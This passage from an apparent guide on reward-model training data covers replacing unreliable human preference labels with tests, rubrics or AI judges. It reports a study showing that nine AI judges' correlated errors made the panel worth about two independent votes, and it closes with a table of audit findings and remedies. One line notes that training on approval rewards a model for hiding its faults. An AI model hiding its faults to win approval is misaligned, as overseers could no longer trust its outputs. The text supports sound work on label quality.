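Repairing labels doesn't help if raters lack the knowledge or time to recognise a good answer. A developer can then replace the raters' labels with automatic tests, a written rubric or feedback from an AI model.

Tests are the best replacement where they exist, because training on correctness rewards a model less for hiding its faults than training on approval does. But someone has to decide what the tests cover and check that the reference answers and graders are sound, which they often were not in the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues reviewed. Liu and colleagues also note that simple rules often can't capture complex preferences. For example, a test can check whether an answer about a lease gives the right notice period, but not whether a worried tenant would find the answer clear.

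A rubric breaks one hard judgement into smaller ones. For the lease question, it might require the answer to state two months, cite clause 14 and avoid unrelated advice. Raters or an AI model can check each point. Benchmark results reported by Liu and colleagues suggest that rubrics suit some qualities better than others. LMUnit, a family of models that score outputs against written criteria, reached 87.2% at recognising factual answers, compared with 84.6% for Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model. But LMUnit scored 54.4% at judging whether answers followed precise instructions, while Skywork scored 66.2%. The best LMUnit model is about nine times larger than Skywork's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric.

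A rubric moves human judgement from the labels to the criteria. Someone must choose the criteria and decide how much a friendly tone counts relative to a missing citation. Training on the rubric doesn't penalise a policy for faults the rubric leaves out, such as a false statement about the deposit. A rubric also doesn't make the judge who applies it reliable, as Mao and colleagues' test of AI judges showed.

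AI feedback is the most flexible replacement for human labels, and it can be better than the labels it replaces. Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker, for example, was more accurate than individual raters. But a single AI judge labels the whole batch, so any bias it has appears throughout.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth as

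k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority scored 72.0%, hardly more than the best single judge (71.8%), and on another dataset it scored 6.5 points less.

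Weighting the judges with Dawid–Skene and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The result may look worse than it would on ordinary data, because people disagreed strongly on a third of the items, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. However, the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a set of preference comparisons. The models are no longer the newest, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes without those mistakes being any more independent.

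A developer who uses AI feedback still needs people to check a sample of the AI's labels, including some on which every judge agreed. If experts can't judge the task either, nobody can measure the AI's error rate, so the developer should split the task into parts that someone can check or leave it out of training.

### Choosing a remedy

Every remedy needs a test on labels that played no part in the repair:

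| What the audit found | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| A few raters make most of the errors | Weight raters by their error tables, with expert labels held fixed | Experts judge new items on which the weighted verdict and the majority differ |
| Most raters miss the same faults | Collect new labels from people who have evidence the first raters lacked; don't reweight | Catch rate on real faults returned to the queue |
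| Raters contradict themselves | Reword the question, offer "no preference", and give unstable answers less weight | Higher consistency on exact repeats, and no more changed verdicts than after removing raters at random |
| Labels flip at random, at a similar rate everywhere | Corrected loss with a cautious flip rate, or more labels | Predicted preferences match the proportions in new, expert-checked labels |
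| Errors cluster in hard items | Expert relabelling of those items | A blind recheck puts the upper end of the error interval below the limit |
| Errors follow a feature such as length | Relabel with evidence, and add pairs in which the better output lacks the feature | The reward model picks the better output when it is the shorter one |
| Raters can't judge the task | Tests, then a rubric, then AI feedback | Experts review a random sample of what the replacement approved |
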